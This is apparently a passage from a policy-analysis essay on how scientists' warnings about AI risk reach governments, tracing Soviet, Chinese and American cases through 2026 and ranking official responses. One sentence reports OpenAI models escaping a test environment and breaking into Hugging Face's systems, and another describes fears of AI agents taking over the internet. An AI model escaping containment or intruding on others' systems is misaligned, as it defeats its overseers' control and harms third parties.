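The selection objection is strong here too. Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of advisers, though the Americans didn't know this when they first met him in 1983. Gorbachev had already stopped testing, and in January 1986, months before the workshop, he had said publicly that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection of a test ban, so the agreement carried out a policy he had already announced. Without the NRDC there might have been no foreign seismometers in Kazakhstan that summer, but Gorbachev's general position would have been the same.

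The effect on American policy is easier to trace and was smaller at first. In February 1986, before anyone had installed a seismometer, the House voted 268 to 148 to urge the president to resume talks on a complete ban. Congressman Edward Markey showed the first NRDC seismograph to the House, and in August it voted 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, on condition that the Soviet Union accept inspections. The timing of the August vote suggests that the stations helped, probably by giving an existing majority for restraint a better answer on verification.

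The administration still refused to stop testing. Congress did not impose a halt until 1992, in a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush decided not to veto. The collapse of the Soviet Union had by then changed the argument far more than three seismic stations could.

Gorbachev's change of position on missile defence in 1987 raises the same difficulty. For years he had refused deep cuts in nuclear arms unless Reagan restricted his missile defence programme. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told Soviet colleagues that this was backwards, because American support for the programme would fade once both sides were disarming. Andrei Sakharov argued something similar in public after his release from exile in December 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memo urging him to separate the two issues, and Gorbachev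 did so soon afterwards. Of the three arguments, only Yakovlev's is known to have reached Gorbachev, but the memo doesn't establish where Yakovlev got the idea.

### From Chinese warnings to an AI safety association

There are no party archives to read for China, but two studies from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, set out the main events in order. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the discussion from scientists to official texts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to explain how the China AI Safety and Development Association was formed.

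In Sheehan's account, prominent Chinese scientists began to discuss extreme risks around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI system that kept improving itself would end in catastrophe unless people took enough countermeasures. Gao advised the government and was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo. That session took place in 2018, three years before the paper, so it is evidence that Gao had access to the leadership but not that he used it to pass on this warning.

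In September 2021 Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which used the same idea in nearly the same words. Sheehan interprets this as the party leadership adopting the committee's language. That is plausible because the experts had written an official document, not just signed a letter, and the initiative's drafters could easily have seen it. But senior party figures had been saying for years that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, apparently with national security in mind. Both texts may have drawn on those statements.

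Andrew Yao and Xue helped write a widely read paper on extreme AI risks, which came out on 24 October 2023. Xi had introduced his initiative on 18 October, so the published paper can't have shaped it. The statement on extinction from May that year and the discussions at a Beijing forum in June could have, but neither study shows that they did.

The association has a clearer history. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley summit. In June 2024 several Chinese experts on a panel in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. That July the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a document that sets economic and social policy for five years. In the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding for the role. In September, in a slide at the United Nations, Yi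 Zeng presented a Chinese research network as roughly equivalent to an institute. The association appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

Its founding document shows traces of foreign influence. It describes the work of other countries' institutes as evaluation, research and setting standards, which Singer and colleagues match to the three functions Britain had given its own institute. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The name puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. Somebody adjusted the text for two audiences, so the Chinese version is the better guide to what the experts asked of their own government.

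The government's role is much less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who announced the association, said it had government support, and the Carnegie paper calls this credible. But the paper does not establish which department gave the support, and it suggests the state planning agency only as a possibility. In June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University.

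| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warnings to the science ministry's norms of 2021 | Xue chaired the committee that issued the norms | That warnings like Gao's prompted the clause on human control |
| Norms of 2021 to Xi's initiative of 2023 | Nearly the same phrase in both | That the drafters took it from the norms |
| Extinction statement of May 2023 to the Bletchley Declaration | Chinese scientists signed first, and China agreed to the Declaration in November | That the signatures affected China's decision |
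| Foreign institutes to the Chinese association | Chinese experts discussed a counterpart, and the founding text describes the foreign institutes' work | That the government approved it for the experts' reasons |
| Association to the Politburo's study session of April 2025 | The session came two months later and warned of unprecedented risks | That the association's members shaped the warning |

The last row matters most for judging whether these experts influence Chinese policy, and it has the weakest evidence. After the session, the party announced that it wanted systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. They are right to be cautious, because the association was only two months old. Its members had been advising the government for years before it formed, so even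 if they did influence the speech, the association may have had nothing to do with it.

Another serious explanation is that the government selected the experts rather than being persuaded by them. The experts who built the association were already close to the state, and the government could choose between several groups that wanted the job. Singer and colleagues think Beijing supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and Sheehan says much the same about its decision to attend Bletchley. In that case, the leadership accepted the experts' offer because it gave China a way to join those discussions. The experts still got an institution they had wanted, which is influence of a sort, but it would not mean that Xi shares Yao's fear that humanity will be eliminated.

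Evangelista's comparison with the Cold War gives another reason for caution. Soviet scientists were valuable to their leaders partly because hardly anyone else talked to Americans. Chinese and American experts, companies and officials have had far more contact, so a Chinese leader could have heard about loss of control from many people. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the kind of access that Velikhov had, and whether the leadership could act on their advice if the security establishment objected.

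Some evidence could distinguish between these explanations even without the archives. If the experts had persuaded the leadership, one would expect domestic rules that burden Chinese developers, since a government that only wanted a seat in international talks would not need them. The closest example so far is a set of safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. They resemble the commitments that international companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which is reasonably good evidence that a foreign idea reached China, but they are voluntary.

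Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following month would give an early indication of the association's influence at home, depending on how seriously top leaders treated the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang's warning and the foreign ministry's action plan from the conference weekend partly met the first criterion by addressing safety, but they did not meet the second because they put no new limit on Chinese developers.

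## Read how governments respond to declarations on AI risk

Officials often react to a statement within days, while tracing its influence can take decades. Some of these officials can speak for their government, so their reactions are usually better evidence of its position than the signatures are. However, an official who praises a letter may not intend to do what it asks.

| Response | What officials do | What it shows about their government's position |
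|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Put the demand into a law, an order or a declaration | The government holds that position, on that date and in that wording |
| Citation | Quote the statement in a speech or document | They find it respectable and useful, but may reject what the signers want |
| Polite notice | Say that they take the subject seriously | Very little, except that they didn't want to brush it aside |
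| Dismissal | Reject the warning or the demand | Opposition to the part they rejected |
| Attribution to a rival | Describe the statement as serving another country | How they see the rival, and little about the subject itself |
| Silence | Say nothing in public | Almost nothing, unless someone asked them directly |

No government has fully adopted the demands of any statement described below, so most of the evidence comes from the weaker kinds of response.

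### Replies to the pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is dated 22 March 2023. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

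The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, just as newspapers were reporting the letter. The white paper proposed no pause and no new regulator. Officials had almost certainly settled the policy before they could read the letter, so although the white paper is good evidence of British policy, it doesn't show how the government responded to the letter.

On 4 April a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. He said that it remained to be seen but "could be", and that companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He acknowledged the concern but did not say whether he supported a pause. His executive order that October is much more informative, because it required developers to report very large training runs but did not stop any of them.

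Governments responded more warmly to the extinction statement of May 2023, which asked for less. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said its risks had to be reduced.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later read the statement out to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak read it out in a speech a week before the Bletchley summit. Sunak added that people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A reader who saw only the quotation would have thought British policy was much closer to the signers' view than it was. The statement was easy to quote because it contains no demand that a leader would have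 to meet or refuse.

### Red lines and superintelligence

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so by early December of that year.

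Two days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He was speaking in a general debate on AI, not strictly replying to the petition. But his words contradict its demand for enforcement, since it is hard to see who would enforce global red lines without some international authority. The day before, however, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with the help of AI. The United States apparently objected to giving an international body control over AI, not to every international safeguard.

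In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signers ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have replied formally.

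### The Capitol Hill panel of April 2026

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public discussion in Washington on existential risk from AI. His guests were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese professors who advise their government, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Some accounts give the date as 30 April because it was already seven that morning for the Chinese guests.

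Critics objected before anybody had spoken. Fox News called the two men "Chinese AI governance officials" and noted that they sit on an expert committee backed by China's science ministry. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China a say in how America handles AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

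Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He added that competition with China did not rule out cooperation on making AI safe.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* is a transcript with a short introduction. Xue, one of the two researchers, said international efforts to control AI risks had been fragmented and not very effective because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and rivalry keeps the major AI countries from cooperating. He proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese scientists could develop safety standards together. Asked about China's own rules, he described a step-by-step approach, from general principles to data laws to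 specific regulations, and said it still had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

Zeng was more pessimistic, saying that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. He linked himself, Xue and Tegmark to the October 2025 statement. He also argued that mathematically provable, completely safe AI may be impossible, so researchers can only make systems as safe as they can. He said people lose control when they hand decisions to AI or can no longer tell when to step in.

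The critics' claim was that these men were in effect speaking for Beijing. Their remarks support this to different degrees:

- **Cooperation.** Xue's call for joint work is close to official policy. In Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson described AI five weeks later as a new challenge that humanity needs to face together.
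- **Chinese regulation.** Both men described their country's rules favourably, and Zeng introduced a new measure from ten ministries on chatbots that imitate people. An official might have said much the same, though probably without mentioning weaknesses.
- **Superintelligence.** Zeng said that people should stop it. The Chinese government has not called for a ban, so on this point he went well beyond the official position.

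No Chinese official said that Xue or Zeng represented the government, and no instruction to them has come to light. Zeng told the audience that scientists needed to keep "a very independent role". This proves little, but the remark on superintelligence is harder to explain as an official message. The critics were right that both men have close ties to the state and would probably avoid contradicting it on a settled question. They could also have argued that the Chinese government likes to see Chinese experts urging caution on Americans. That would explain why the authorities tolerated the appearance, which they could presumably have prevented, but it would not make the guests their spokesmen.

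Nobody signed a statement at the meeting, but *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reported that the four scholars had "issued a joint warning". Xue is the institute's dean. The scholars agreed that people might lose control of advanced AI and that countries should work together. However, Zeng told Krueger that he "respectfully" disagreed about how a superintelligence would treat people. Krueger expected it to treat them as people treat other species, whereas Zeng thought it could learn to be altruistic. A joint text would have had to settle that difference or leave it out. "Joint warning" is the institute's summary, so nobody can cite it as something that all four endorsed.

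The panel and the reaction to it were also poor guides to American policy. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* describes Sanders as breaking from the approach of both parties. Bessent's post has much more authority than the senator's event because he was in the cabinet, but he objected to another country setting the standard and said nothing against talks. The White House was already considering AI for the agenda of the Beijing summit. Trump and Xi agreed there in May, within weeks of Bessent's post, to hold talks between their governments, so it would have been a mistake to read the post as a refusal to discuss AI with China.

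### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The signers' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", in a passage quoted in Communicate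 Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

The reported number of signers depends on the date. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 1,134. Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day after publication, and by 4 August there were more than 1,300.

These employees signed alongside company leaders, unlike the American agency staff who defied their bosses by signing letters of dissent in 2025. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, several of the company's co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. The petition is therefore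 evidence of what the companies' leaders were willing to support. Altman's conversations show that he had access to the White House, but not that anyone there agreed with him.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", although the signers had asked for tools rather than rules. His statement is therefore evidence of support for the petition but a poor guide to its contents.

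The government's actions that summer were stricter than much of what its officials said. Nolan reports that two Anthropic models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration was willing to hold back particular models, but that does not mean it supported an international system for pacing all of them.

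### The chief executives' call in September

The July signers asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. Many people confuse their petition with a call on 12 September for the industry to slow down straight away. Amodei made that call in an essay, arguing that safety measures needed time to catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him. Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

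A reporter asked Trump the question the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying "We can put guardrails", but he also said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He dismissed the warning and, in effect, the slowdown, though he left room for some regulation. According to Stanciuc, he had also dismissed fears of extinction three days before the interview. That remark can't have been a response to the chief executives, but it shows that they hadn't prompted a new position.

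Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, expected meetings that week on what to do next. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, another adviser, thought the fears were "becoming a panic". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and a big meeting with industry leaders. Two days later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were "not rushing to act".

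Kratsios gave the most direct reply in a Fox News interview on 20 September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a Business Insider report on the interview in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). Kratsios said companies could simply stop if they believed they were building something unsafe, and did not need anyone to force them. He also said the government already had the tools to deal with such problems, and that talking to China about avoiding shared risks was very important.

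Kratsios has a point, because a company that calls its own product dangerous and keeps building it gives people reason to doubt its sincerity. But he did not answer the companies' main argument. The July signers had written that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is why they wanted help with coordination. A company that stops while its rivals continue falls behind without removing the danger. His reply is good evidence that the White House did not want to force a slowdown, but weaker evidence of its view on a slowdown that all the companies agreed to.

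The day before that interview, Trump had said that his administration would do nothing to stifle AI, and announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control. A government can dismiss a warning and still prepare for part of what it describes, so a reader who recorded only the dismissal would miss part of its position.

### Beijing's answer about fear-mongering

On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the same essay. The question covered the chief executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would put American security at risk. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), records a three-sentence answer. Guo said that AI was consequential for human wellbeing, that all parties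 should promote its open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He named nobody and did not say whether AI development should slow down.

Journalists had to decide which part of the question Guo was answering. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) connects his remarks with the call to slow down. Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) connects them with Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China. The headline of another version of the story, Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), attributes the fear-mongering to Amodei, which Guo had not done. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*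 (2026), in the state-run Global Times, treats the ministry's remarks as criticism of Amodei's claims about China.

The reading about China seems more likely, because "confrontation" and "vicious competition" are complaints about rivalry between countries. Under either reading, Guo did not say that the risks of AI were imaginary. Saying so would have contradicted Xi, who had called in July for measures to prevent loss of control.

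Several other Chinese reactions appeared within about two weeks, and they differ greatly in authority. The table ranks them, with Xi's own statements at the top for comparison.

| Source | Standing | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's Shanghai speech in July and his proposals at the BRICS summit on 12 and 13 September | Head of state | China's position: keep AI under human control and spread it to more countries |
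| Guo's answer on 14 September | Foreign ministry spokesperson, speaking for China | The official line on the question, as far as he answered it |
| Article by the head of the Ministry of State Security | Minister, writing about his own field | Strong evidence that the government takes AI security risks seriously |
| Xinhua's report of Guo's answer | State news agency | A reliable record of an official's words, but the context is the agency's choice |
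| Post by Yuyuantantian on 30 August | Social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV | A possible signal that the government can disown |
| Global Times editorial and articles | State-run newspaper | A tolerated and probably welcome opinion |
| Chinese academics quoted in the Global Times | Private experts whom a state newspaper selected | Their own views |

The minister's article and Guo's answer are hard to rank. A minister outranks a spokesperson, but Guo was answering a foreign reporter on behalf of the state, while the minister was calling for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Guo's answer is the better source for China's reply to Amodei, and the minister's article is the better source for China's view of the danger.

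On the same weekend as the call for a slowdown, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI at the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, and said that China would help to build a BRICS open-source community. These proposals are easy to overlook because they had nothing to do with Amodei, but they are better evidence that Beijing's priority was to spread AI than Guo's answer is. However, a government can favour wider access and still accept limits on the most powerful systems.

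The Yuyuantantian post shows what can go wrong when readers ignore the ranking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post said the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. The headline attributes these terms to China. Less than four weeks later the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue, with no public sign that Washington had supplied the proof. Readers should not have recorded the demand as a condition set by China, because it may have been a bargaining position, or whoever runs the account may have been writing without instructions.

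### Taking a rival's scientists for its government

The critics of the Capitol Hill panel treated two Chinese professors almost as officials. Chinese commentators can make the same mistake about Americans. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down and the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A reader in Beijing who took his essay for American policy would have been roughly right about the chips but wrong about the slowdown, which Trump rejected the next day. Anthropic was also unlikely to be speaking for the US government, which had recently kept two of Anthropic's models off the market.

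Experts and their governments often agree, so it is easy to mistake an expert's personal opinion for official policy. The points on which they differ, such as superintelligence for Zeng and speed for Amodei, are a better guide to whether the expert is speaking for the government. If an expert departs from official policy on the main question, and no official has claimed or confirmed the remark, the simplest explanation is that the expert was giving a personal opinion.

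The error can also do practical harm. American politicians who treat every Chinese scientist as an agent of the Communist Party lose a source of information about what people in Beijing worry about. Sanders's critics were closer to this mistake. An enthusiastic supporter of the panel could easily have made the opposite one, taking the same scientists as proof that the Chinese government will accept a ban on superintelligence. Politicians who believe that may negotiate on a false assumption.

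### Taking one legislator or newspaper for the state

In the spring and summer of 2026, one American senator wanted to cooperate with China on AI, one congressman thought this gave Beijing a say, and another congressman supported the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. None of them could commit the United States to a position. House Speaker Johnson has more influence, but even he gave two rather different impressions on the same day. He called AI safety a top priority for Congress, but Chen, citing Axios, reports him as saying that Congress would not lead the effort to regulate it.

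Appearing on a legislature's website doesn't give a statement much more authority. A letter on a member's page of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges AI laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The writers say they do not mean it to replace government action. Unless the Assembly votes for the letter, it represents only the view of its signers.

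Newspapers cause a similar confusion in both countries. Pekingnology quotes the headline of a Washington Post editorial that called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". The Post is privately owned, and the US president agreed to AI talks with China soon afterwards. The Global Times is closer to its government because the state runs it, but its editorials still don't commit the government to anything. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's position with Xi's. This comparison is reasonable because it relies on the two presidents, whereas comparing the Washington Post with the Global Times would show much less about their governments' positions.

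Replacing the country's name in a headline with the person or body that spoke helps readers judge whether it reports an official position. "Beijing hits back" becomes "a foreign ministry spokesperson hits back", which is still an official response. "China sets terms" becomes "a social media account sets terms", which is much weaker evidence of the government's position.

### Taking silence for consent

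The Chinese government does not seem to have answered either the 2023 pause letter, which Chinese scientists had signed, or the superintelligence statement. Its silence is weak evidence that it has no objection, because governments leave most open letters unanswered, whether they like them or not. Suppose, for illustration, that a government ignores 95 per cent of the letters it agrees with and 90 per cent of those it opposes. If it was equally likely to agree with a letter or oppose it, its silence raises the probability that it agrees from 50 to only about 51 per cent. Beijing's tolerance of the Chinese signers also doesn't mean that it accepts their demands.

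What an official leaves out is more informative when a reporter has asked about it directly. A reporter asked Guo about slowing down AI, and he answered without mentioning speed. He could easily have rejected a slowdown but didn't, which suggests that Beijing either had not decided or wanted to keep its options open before Xi's visit to Washington ten days later. He may also have just given a prepared answer on AI. None of these explanations amounts to consent, and an official would still have to say whether China would accept a slowdown.
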